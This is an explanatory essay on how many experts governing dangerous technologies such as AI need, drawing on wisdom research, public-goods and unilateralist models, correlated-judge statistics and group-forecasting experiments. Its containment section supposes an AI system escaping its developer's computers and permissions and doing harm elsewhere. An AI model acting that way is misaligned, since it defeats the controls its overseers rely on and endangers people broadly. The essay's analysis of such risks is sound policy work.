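# How many wise and competent people are needed to steer advanced technology safely, and how such capacity is built

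## The question and the main answers to it

Some technologies, such as nuclear power, the engineering of viruses and artificial intelligence (AI), can do enormous harm as well as good. Governing such a technology means deciding how people may develop and use it, and enforcing those decisions. That work takes scientists who understand the technology, officials with the power to refuse permits, inspectors, and operators. Specialists in nuclear engineering and public health have long asked how many such people a society needs and how it finds and trains them.

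AI has made these questions pressing. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but methods for controlling them are still imperfect. It also takes years to train an expert, and developers release new models every few months.

### Four tasks

The number of people needed depends on what they have to do. Governing advanced technology involves at least four tasks, and each requires a different number of people.

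Replacing CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, required people to judge what should be done and to discover how to do it. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recounts how governments made that judgement and, under the Montreal Protocol, required a worldwide switch to other gases. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier, and it came to support the switch partly because it stood to sell the replacements. A few delegations could settle what should be done, but adding more delegates would not have produced a new refrigerant.

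A third task is checking that others comply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this when they visit nuclear sites and compare the uranium and plutonium they find with what the government has declared. A fourth is operating a dangerous system day by day, as the crew in a reactor's control room does. For checking and operating, at least, the number of people needed clearly depends on the amount of work, since more sites need more inspectors and more reactors running round the clock need more crews.

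The number of people needed for discovery can't be estimated this way, because it depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows that beforehand. The main problem of discovery in AI safety is alignment, which means getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares its difficulty with that of the Apollo programme and of P versus NP, the mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. The paper considers an Apollo-sized difficulty very possible and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. The two would require very different workforces. Apollo employed hundreds of thousands of people, whereas solving a question like P versus NP depends on finding the right idea, and ten thousand more engineers might not help.

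### Competence, wisdom and capacity

Competence is the skill and knowledge to do a given task well. Examiners can test a reactor operator's competence, for instance, by staging a fault in a simulator. Wisdom is good judgement about aims, uncertainty, other people's interests and one's own limits. A competent engineer who lacks wisdom can build an excellent plant that a wiser engineer would have advised against.

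Psychologists have tried to define wisdom more exactly. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle their differences, and in 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the result, the common wisdom model. Its short definition of wisdom, as quoted in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021), is the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes the kind Grossmann and colleagues meant: knowing the limits of what one knows, considering several points of view and balancing them, all while taking the context into account. For the moral part, the University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, lists a sense of shared humanity, a focus on the common good and the pursuit of truth.

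Kristjánsson and colleagues report two main complaints from psychologists about the model, that it neglects emotion and that it is vague about what morality requires. Judith Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, added that it describes wise reasoning, which may not carry over into wise behaviour. After twenty years of studying wisdom, she wrote, she could give an answer to a stranger's problem that would probably score as wise, but she still slammed doors, or wanted to, in some family conflicts and useless meetings.

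Her worry matters for anyone who hopes to select wise people, because the results of existing wisdom tests agree only weakly. For *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) used newspaper and radio advertisements in the Austrian province of Carinthia to recruit 47 people whom somebody else considered particularly wise. They recruited another 123 for comparison. Everyone filled in three questionnaires about themselves and took a performance test, in which they talked through what a person might do on realising that they had not achieved what they once wanted. Trained raters scored transcripts from the 47 nominees and 47 of the others on five criteria, including how well the speaker recognised uncertainty. The performance test correlated with the questionnaires at between 0.23 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Even at 0.30, two measures share only about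 9 per cent of their variation.

The nominees scored higher on all four measures, but on the performance test the gap became marginal once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, so the raters may have been partly rewarding schooling. Questionnaires rely on people's own reports, and a truly wise person is unlikely to claim to be wise. Nine years later, Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, still found that correlations between different measures tended to be no larger than 0.30, and noted that the field had no external criterion for who is wise. A government that wants wise regulators therefore cannot select them by test score.

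An organisation may have more control over the setting in which its staff make decisions than over how wise they are. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, 2020) argues that wisdom depends on the situation as well as the person. Part of the evidence is that people tend to reason more wisely about social problems than about personal ones, even though they know more about the personal ones. If something similar is true of organisations, a company's own staff may be badly placed to judge its product, however wise they are individually. This is a conjecture, since much of the research concerns marriages, quarrels and careers.

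Capacity means the people able to do a governing task, together with the authority, money and access they need to do it, because competence and wisdom achieve nothing without power. A hundred skilled inspectors provide very little capacity if the plant's owner may turn them away. Composition is the mix of roles, disciplines, seniority and employers among the people counted. It matters because two groups of the same size can differ completely. One group of three hundred might consist of young programmers at two companies, and another of programmers, lawyers, former regulators and a few people who have run a laboratory.

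People who measure the size of a field mostly count full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two half-time researchers count as one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), for example, puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 FTEs, counting people whose main work is reducing severe risks from AI.

Three more terms describe how a field grows. Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge or improve a field through courses, fellowships, posts, centres and funding. The talent pipeline is the series of steps by which people enter a field, train, find jobs and become senior. A field can be short of people at one step while it turns them away at another. Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers that a field or organisation can supervise without a loss of quality. If an agency has ten experienced inspectors who can each train two recruits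 a year, it can absorb twenty, and hiring fifty would far exceed its capacity.

### Four answers

Writers on AI have given four main answers to the question of how many people are needed. They seldom say what task the people would do, though most have discovery in mind.

One answer is that a few exceptional people decide the outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached this view by counting researchers. In a 2023 essay he compared about 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole. By his estimate, about seven of the roughly 400 people at OpenAI worked on aligning AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. The research itself troubled him more than these numbers. Current methods relied on people to judge an AI system's output, but people would not be able to judge the output of a system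 that outperformed them, and he found hardly any research that addressed this problem directly. A year later, in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that children imagine heroic scientists and calm leaders will take charge when things get serious, but that in reality it is "usually just a few folks behind the scenes". He guessed that a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming.

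This claim is about who matters, and Aschenbrenner did not conclude from it that a few people would be enough. In 2023 he wanted the world's best machine-learning researchers to join the effort, supported by billion-dollar projects. His model was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get covid vaccines into production quickly.

Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace had asked for something much larger in 2022. By their estimate about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, and the field probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. Even ten thousand people for twenty years comes to 200,000 years of work, which a field of 150 would need more than 1,300 years to supply. (Aschenbrenner's figure of 300, only a year later, was twice theirs, a sign of how much such counts depend on who qualifies.)

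They argued mainly from history. Outside the early days of science, they said, thousands or tens of thousands of scientists typically work for decades for each one who makes a significant breakthrough. Slow progress by 150 people was therefore about what one should expect, and not evidence that the problem was insoluble. They also distrusted the researchers' own pessimism, since Wilbur Wright had thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped to achieve it.

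In a long reply to the post, one reader argued that the policy would backfire. The critic wrote that a company with a hard technical problem sends its very best people and supports them well, rather than sending ten thousand, and that large groups drift towards conformity. A business can at least measure its success in money, but alignment has no such measure, so a crowd of newcomers would chase proxies for progress, as psychologists had chased statistical significance. The critic also described a problem of absorptive capacity, reporting that leading researchers were already complaining that newcomers took up their time and made their surroundings worse for thinking.

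A defender of the post answered that larger numbers need not mean one big organisation. Many small groups, like start-up companies, would try more approaches and raise the odds that one of them was right, and it would be surprising if 150 happened to be the ideal size. The critic replied that most newcomers to alignment need a mentor and want to belong to a community, which pulls them towards existing approaches. The case for tens of thousands of researchers therefore depends largely on whether each additional one would make an independent attempt rather than work on existing ideas.

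Nielsen's essay leads to a different answer, that institutions and authority matter more than the number of capable people. He argues that markets supply enough safety when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets supply too little safety when the harm comes late, is spread thinly over many people or is hard to measure, as with asbestos and leaded fuel. Many car companies also opposed seat-belt laws for years. For dangers that markets handle badly, Nielsen thinks safety has come from arrangements built for the purpose outside the market, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, clean-air laws and the Montreal Protocol. He expects advanced AI to bring both kinds of danger and concludes that better institutions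 are desperately needed.

Nielsen does not estimate how many people are needed. The number still matters, since institutions need staff, but his argument suggests that hiring more experts will not by itself protect anyone from a danger that their employers have no short-term interest in preventing. Someone must also have the authority to act on what the experts find.

The remaining answer is that AI systems will soon do most of the work, so the supply of human researchers will stop being the limit. OpenAI adopted a version of this in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team. The plan was to build an AI system of roughly human ability that could do alignment research, then use it to align a somewhat more capable successor, and so on in small steps. This is attractive because a human researcher takes years to train, while a company with one working AI researcher can run as many copies as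 its computers allow. Aschenbrenner, discussing OpenAI's approach earlier that year, called it probably the closest anyone had to a plausible plan. He also found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one, and thought it should be the fallback.

A critic in *openai launches superalignment taskforce* doubted that people could safely use AI system A to align B, B to align C, and C to align D. The critic argued that a flaw in A would likely pass to the later systems, and that small steps do not solve the basic problem of a less capable mind aligning a more capable one. On this view, automation shifts the shortage to people who can judge research, because a company could have any amount of research and still lack people able to tell whether it was sound.

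## Theory: how numbers and quality combine

Whether ten more people would help depends on how people's efforts combine into one result. Writers who rely on a few exceptional people and writers who want tens of thousands often disagree about this, though seldom openly. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have built simple mathematical models of several of the possibilities. These models leave out almost everything about real organisations, so nobody can use them to calculate the right number of inspectors or researchers. They are still useful for finding out what would have to be true for a larger group to do better than a smaller one.

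### The best, the worst or the sum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions combine into something a whole community shares. In the ordinary case they add up, as when volunteers clear litter from a beach. In a weakest-link case the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If each household along a river builds its own stretch of dyke, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. In a best-shot case only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

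In a correction to that article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula that covers the sum, the weakest link and the cases in between. Rank the contributions from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, and give each a weight w:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, X is the sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, X is the smallest contribution. If the last weight is 1 and the rest are 0, X is the largest contribution, or "best shot". If the weights fall from the first term to the last, every contribution counts, but the smallest count most.

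Suppose three AI developers put 2, 6 and 10 units of effort into containment, which means keeping an AI system within the computers and permissions its developer has given it. A donor can pay for four more units at one of them.

| How efforts combine | Start (2, 6, 10) | Four more at the weakest (6, 6, 10) | Four more at the strongest (2, 6, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 14 |
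| Weakest link | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

If a system that escaped from any one developer could do harm everywhere, containment is close to a weakest-link problem, in which safety staff at the most careful company can't make up for carelessness at another. If each of five developers has a 95 per cent chance of containing its systems for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With twenty developers, it is about 36 per cent.

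Scientific discovery is closer to a best shot, since the world needs a proof or a vaccine design only once. Even so, the chance of success depends on the number of teams as well as their quality. If each of a hundred teams has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten such teams, it is less than 10 per cent. A single brilliant team with a 63 per cent chance would do as well as the hundred. Whether it is better to add teams or to seek more able ones depends on how much teams differ in ability and on whether their attempts are independent.

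Inspectors' contributions add up when they are working through a list of sites, because twice as many inspectors can visit twice as many sites. Inspection becomes a weakest-link problem when somebody is trying to cheat, because a government that wants to hide uranium, for example, will choose the site that inspectors visit least.

Hirshleifer's distinction also matters for how willingly people contribute. In a best-shot case, everyone is tempted to free-ride by waiting for somebody else to do the work. In a weakest-link case, anyone who holds back lowers the total for everyone, themselves included. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on participants who chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed them.

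Even so, contributors in a weakest-link case can give too little. In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, two contributors match each other step by step, because giving more than the other achieves nothing. Each has a maximum it would not exceed however much the other gave, so they stop at the lower of the two maximums, which is generally below the level that would be best for the pair. A careful AI developer in that position gains nothing by tightening its own containment further, and might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's.

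The best-shot model fails when nobody can tell which shot was best. A hit on a missile is obvious, but if a hundred research teams each propose a way to align AI and only one proposal is correct, the world benefits only if somebody can identify it. Different models can also apply to the same technology at different stages. One company's discovery of a replacement for CFCs would have been enough for everyone, but protecting the ozone layer then depended on manufacturers across the world switching to it.

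### When anyone can act alone

Much the same arithmetic applies to people who can each take a dangerous step without anyone's permission. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

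Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate a general problem. Imagine N people who all want the common good, each of whom could take some step that would in fact do harm. Each estimates its value separately and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

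1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 5 per cent this is about 23 per cent for five people and 64 per cent for twenty. The harm occurs because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is reckless or selfish and their estimates are right on average.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that one person judges the step worthwhile, from how harmful the step is. They treat each person's estimate as the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a harm as large as a typical error, p is about 16 per cent. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about a half.

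Multiplying (1 − p) by itself N times is correct only if errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. Experts read the same reports and attend the same conferences, so their errors tend to overlap. If all twenty judged identically, the chance that at least one makes a mistake would remain 5 per cent. If their errors partly overlap, the chance lies between 5 per cent and the 64 per cent for independent errors. Shared errors therefore reduce the danger from lone actors, but they also mean that many people make the same mistake at once.

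Bostrom and colleagues discuss three remedies. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This requires them to know of one another, and it fails when the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a virus spread through the air.

Another remedy needs no communication. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize's value the most, so they bid less than their estimate. In the same way, a scientist can reason that if she alone would publish, she has probably overestimated the benefits. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should proceed whenever their estimate is above zero, but each of two people should proceed only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, a limitation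 acknowledged in the paper.

The remaining remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. They might defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than others. Voting works better still. If five people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that a majority of them err is only about 0.1 per cent.

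Deciding by vote requires choosing who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an initiative harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those able to act would exclude them. For example, a vote among frontier AI companies would leave out scientists who had declined to build frontier AI systems.

The formula also applies to vetoes. If twenty officials can each block a project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, they will block about 64 per cent of good projects. But vetoes also protect strongly against harmful projects. If a harmful project needs approval from two officials who each err independently 5 per cent of the time, both will wrongly approve it in only one case in 400. An agency that adds staff may therefore become more reckless or more obstructive, depending on what each person is allowed to do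 alone.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so deferring to them would have meant silence. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also allow that in the past lone action may have usefully offset too much respect for authority. An online critique, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends lone action more strongly. The dispute is over how often the steps people consider are harmful and how reluctant people already are to act alone, not over the formula. The case for restraint is strongest where nobody can undo the step, as with releasing a virus.

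### Averaging judges who share their errors

A committee that averages its members' estimates does not leave the decision to the most optimistic of them. Its members' errors partly cancel, but how far they cancel depends on how similar they are. Suppose that each of n judges makes a random error with variance σ², which is the average squared error, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then

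σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the judges' average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². The number of covariances grows about as fast as n², so a part equal to ρσ² remains however many judges join.

At ρ = 0.3, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.37σ², and a hundred reduce it only to about 0.31σ², so the extra ninety remove just 6 per cent of the original variance. In general, n judges do as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent ones. Ten judges are therefore equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, and a hundred to 3.3. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is also about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and noted that they "tend to be remarkably low".

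Real experts can be more alike than that. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) is based on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which in recent decades has had about forty participants each quarter. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth. At the shortest horizon, averaging five forecasters reduced the squared error of growth forecasts by about 16 per cent, and averaging fifteen by about 18 per cent. For inflation, the reductions were 34 and 39 per cent. Averaging five to ten representative forecasters gave most of the benefit.

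The difference between growth and inflation probably reflects the methods forecasters use. Simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, so forecasters tend to agree on growth, but they try a wider range of models for inflation. Diebold and colleagues report figures for a typical group of five, but they do not conclude that forty participants are too many, because a particular five may be much worse.

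Correlated errors are also a problem for the plan to use AI systems as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025, a thousand pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence of each pair related to the first. The answer that most of a hundred human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges on three such tasks.

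*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already in use. Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most similar pairs in that panel came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to, though newer models may behave differently.

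A regulator's composition can therefore matter more than its size. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about 3.6 independent ones, which is more than any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.3. An agency with ten engineers from the same company might gain more from adding a few people with different training than from adding ninety more engineers from that company.

Averaging judgements does not reduce an error that everyone shares. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates judges' random errors from their common bias and shows that the average retains all of the bias. If every expert on a plant underestimates the risk of flooding by half, the average of their estimates is also too low by half, even with a thousand experts. A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. On one of Kohli's other tasks, the best model was right 84 per cent of the time and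 the majority 78 per cent, although nobody could have identified that model without already knowing the answers.

When members of a group are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. If three people each have an independent 40 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right only 35 per cent of the time. People could usually be wrong about a technology so new that their experience misleads them. *The more the merrier?* also concludes that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is correct.

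### Diverse groups and able groups

Since people with different training tend to make different errors, an employer might prefer a varied group to a group of the best candidates. The best-known argument for this is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their computer simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs called agents search for high values. Each agent is defined by three different numbers from 1 to 12. The agent (1, 4, 11) checks the point one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same for four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats this until none of the three steps reaches a higher value.

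Hong and Page ranked all possible agents by their average results, then formed a team of the ten best and a team of ten chosen at random. When one member got stuck, the next took over from the same point, until nobody could find an improvement. Over 50 trials, the random teams averaged 94.5 and the teams of the best agents 92.6. When step lengths could go up to 20, the random teams scored 96.1 and the best agents 93.5. The best agents used many of the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

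Hong and Page also proved a theorem that rests on four assumptions: no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent can always find the best solution, for every solution short of the best some agent can improve on it, and a single agent is the best performer. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group beats a group of the best performers from a larger random draw. Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

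In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it also requires that no two solutions have the same value, and argued that the corrected version is trivial. Fifty rolls of a die to choose among six agents will almost certainly select all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. With 10,000 rolls, the fifty best performers will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same agent, which by assumption do no better than one copy and sometimes fail.

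No employer faces this choice, because job applicants don't come in identical copies and two people with the same skills can divide the work between them. Thompson said the simulation demonstrated the value of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

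*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects most of her objections but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disagreed with her even on that point. They repeated the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 random landscapes. Teams they built to cover as many step lengths as possible did better still. Hong and Page's measure of diversity did not capture this advantage because it counted the agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as quite different, although both use the same three steps.

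But Grim and colleagues also found a flaw in how people had applied the result to experts. On a random landscape, an agent's score on one problem doesn't predict its score on the next, so the "best" agents were lucky. A real expert can be expected to do well on new problems of the same kind. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother by setting a random value only every few points and drawing straight lines between them. Once these values were more than about four points apart on average, the teams of best performers did slightly better than the random teams. This was also roughly where success on one landscape began to predict success on another. When agents could use a wider range of step lengths, the random teams did better again.

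Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, changed the theorem's assumptions, including by removing the identical copies, and derived the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when. That seems right. A director choosing between the ten highest-scoring applicants and ten varied ones can learn from the simulations only that people who know the same methods may get stuck at the same point.

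This is hard to apply to AI safety, because every agent in the model sees at once whether a new solution is better than the old one, and all the agents agree. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement, and a more varied group may disagree more. The landscape in AI safety could still be closer to the random kind, since success on past problems may not carry over to new ones.

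### The cost of coordination

People who work together have to talk to one another, whether or not they are a varied group. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project before they can contribute, and the people who teach them would otherwise be finishing it.

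Suppose five programmers have 20 person-months of work left, which would take them four months. Their manager adds three recruits, who need three months to become useful and meanwhile each take up half of one colleague's time. For those three months the team completes 3.5 person-months of work a month instead of 5, so 9.5 person-months remain. All eight people then need another 1.2 months, and the project ends slightly later than it would have without the recruits. Had 60 person-months remained, the same recruits would have shortened the project from twelve months to about nine. Brooks's law thus fails when enough work remains for the recruits to make up for the time lost to training them.

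Larger groups also have to spend more time on communication. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, which is about 27 times as many pairs for five times as many people. If each pair spent half an hour of a 40-hour week keeping each other informed, ten people would have a combined 355 hours left for other work, forty would have 820, fifty would have only 775, and 81 would have none.

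Few organisations work like this, because managers divide people into teams. Five teams of ten, whose leaders also talk to one another, need 235 channels instead of 1,225. Inspectors who visit separate sites need fewer still, so an inspectorate can grow more easily than a team writing one program. A defender of Woods and Ace proposed many small alignment groups, which would also avoid most of this communication. Groups that seldom talk may duplicate each other's work, but their errors are also more likely to stay independent, which helps in a best-shot problem.

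### Growth limited by supervision

Training also limits how fast a whole field can grow. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and is not based on any published study. Each senior person trains k juniors for T years, after which a share r of them become senior and begin to train others. If nobody leaves, the number of seniors multiplies by 1 + kr every T years.

If there are two juniors per senior and half the juniors become senior after three years, the number of seniors doubles every three years, or grows by about 26 per cent a year. Going from 100 seniors to 1,000 takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten years. Other assumptions change the result considerably.

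| Assumption | Seniors multiply every three years by | Years from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two juniors per senior, half become senior | 2 | 10 |
| Four juniors per senior, half become senior | 3 | 6.3 |
| Four juniors per senior, a quarter become senior | 2 | 10 |
| As in the first row, but one senior in five leaves every three years | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| As in the first row, but 200 experienced outsiders join at the start | 2 | 5.2 |

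The second and third rows show why absorptive capacity matters. Doubling the number of juniors speeds up growth only if supervision stays good enough. If each junior gets half the attention and is half as likely to become senior, the field grows no faster, while twice as many people spend three years in training. Employers in AI safety report that supervisors are scarce.

Recruiting people who are already experienced in other fields, such as nuclear inspectors or security engineers, may be a faster way to grow (last row). The calculation optimistically assumes that they can fully supervise from the first day. They would bring competence in their old field and perhaps good judgement, but somebody would have to teach them the new one.

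The model fails where a field has plenty of willing supervisors but is held back by something else, such as a lack of money for junior posts or too few good applicants. Some knowledge also doesn't need a supervisor to pass it on, since one lecturer can teach a thousand people the physics of a reactor. Judgement about when to shut the reactor down probably takes longer to teach, and T may then be closer to ten years than three.

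Training also reduces the senior work a field can do now. If each junior takes up a tenth of a senior's time, a field with two juniors per senior loses a fifth of its senior work, and a field with four loses two fifths. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time is left, as it does when adding people to a late software project. If the most important decisions about a technology will come within three years, this kind of training will produce no new seniors in time to make them.

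## Experiments on the judgement of groups

Some kinds of judgement take far less than ten years to teach. In a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies, about 45 minutes of training made volunteers better at predicting political events, and the benefit lasted the eight to ten months of each year's contest. Psychologists have also tested how many judges a group needs and who should belong to it. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with checkable answers, such as the height of a tower or the next inflation figure. Most of the hard questions about a new technology lack such answers, so the results should be applied to them with some care.

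### A few selected judges or the whole crowd

Jack Soll, who teaches management at Duke University, asks his students how much money in nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, one student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses is off by $35, and the average of three is off by $30. Expanding a group from ten people to fifty improves accuracy only as much as going from one person to two.

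If some judges are better than others, leaving out the worst may make a group more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) compared three policies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone, and averaging a few people with good records. They tested these on 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each policy's error as a percentage of the average judge's error. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

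| Whose estimates count | Laboratory questions | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge in the last round | 88 | 85 |
| Best judge over all earlier rounds | 75 | 90 |
| Everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 66 | 74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | 58 | 76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best judge. Their advantage over the whole panel was slight, and in the laboratory data it was not statistically reliable on average. Three economists chosen for the accuracy of their last forecast had an error of 75, about 5 per cent below the whole panel's 79.

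The judge with the best past record does badly because past success is partly luck. The *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists for the second half of 2005. For the next six months, Sohn's forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

The best size for a small crowd varied with the data. In the laboratory, it took five judges to match the whole group when they were chosen on the last round alone. When they were chosen on a longer record, two matched the group and seven beat it. In the version published in 2014, Mannes and colleagues extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommended five judges. The Fuqua School of Business describes a comparison in which the ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and adding more economists made the average worse. These results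 support choosing a handful of judges, but they don't establish an exact number.

Mannes and colleagues also tested whether people choose judges well. They paid 80 students according to how accurately they predicted an interest rate over 24 rounds, using the forecasts of 11 economists. Half the students could follow either one economist or the average of all 11, and they followed one economist 80 per cent of the time. The others could average any subset and most often chose two, which was too few. Averaging the top two from the previous round gave an average error of 0.51, against 0.48 for all 11, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 in every round.

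Picking good judges in advance requires a record of their past answers to similar questions. Fantasy football has such records for millions of players, and *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* confirms that small groups of good players, picked in advance, beat the larger crowd. An agency choosing advisers to estimate the chance of a serious AI accident has no such record. It would have to rely on reputation or confidence, and Mannes and colleagues cite evidence that confident and talkative people mislead others about how much they know.

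### Small groups that talk

In these comparisons the judges worked separately. Discussion could make a group worse by making its members' errors more alike. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight in groups of five. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

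The average of the answers from four five-person groups, 20 people in all, had an error 49 per cent lower than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers. Neither one group's answer nor the average of two groups' answers was more accurate than the average of their members' first answers.

After discussion, the answers of people in the same group moved closer together, but the groups' answers moved further apart from one another. The answers each group agreed on were slightly less biased than the average of its members' first answers. Averaging the second answers of five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than averaging all the first answers in the auditorium. On the four questions that nobody had discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3 per cent.

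Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident member, but the real groups did better than every rule. When the researchers repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 people, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had reached agreement.

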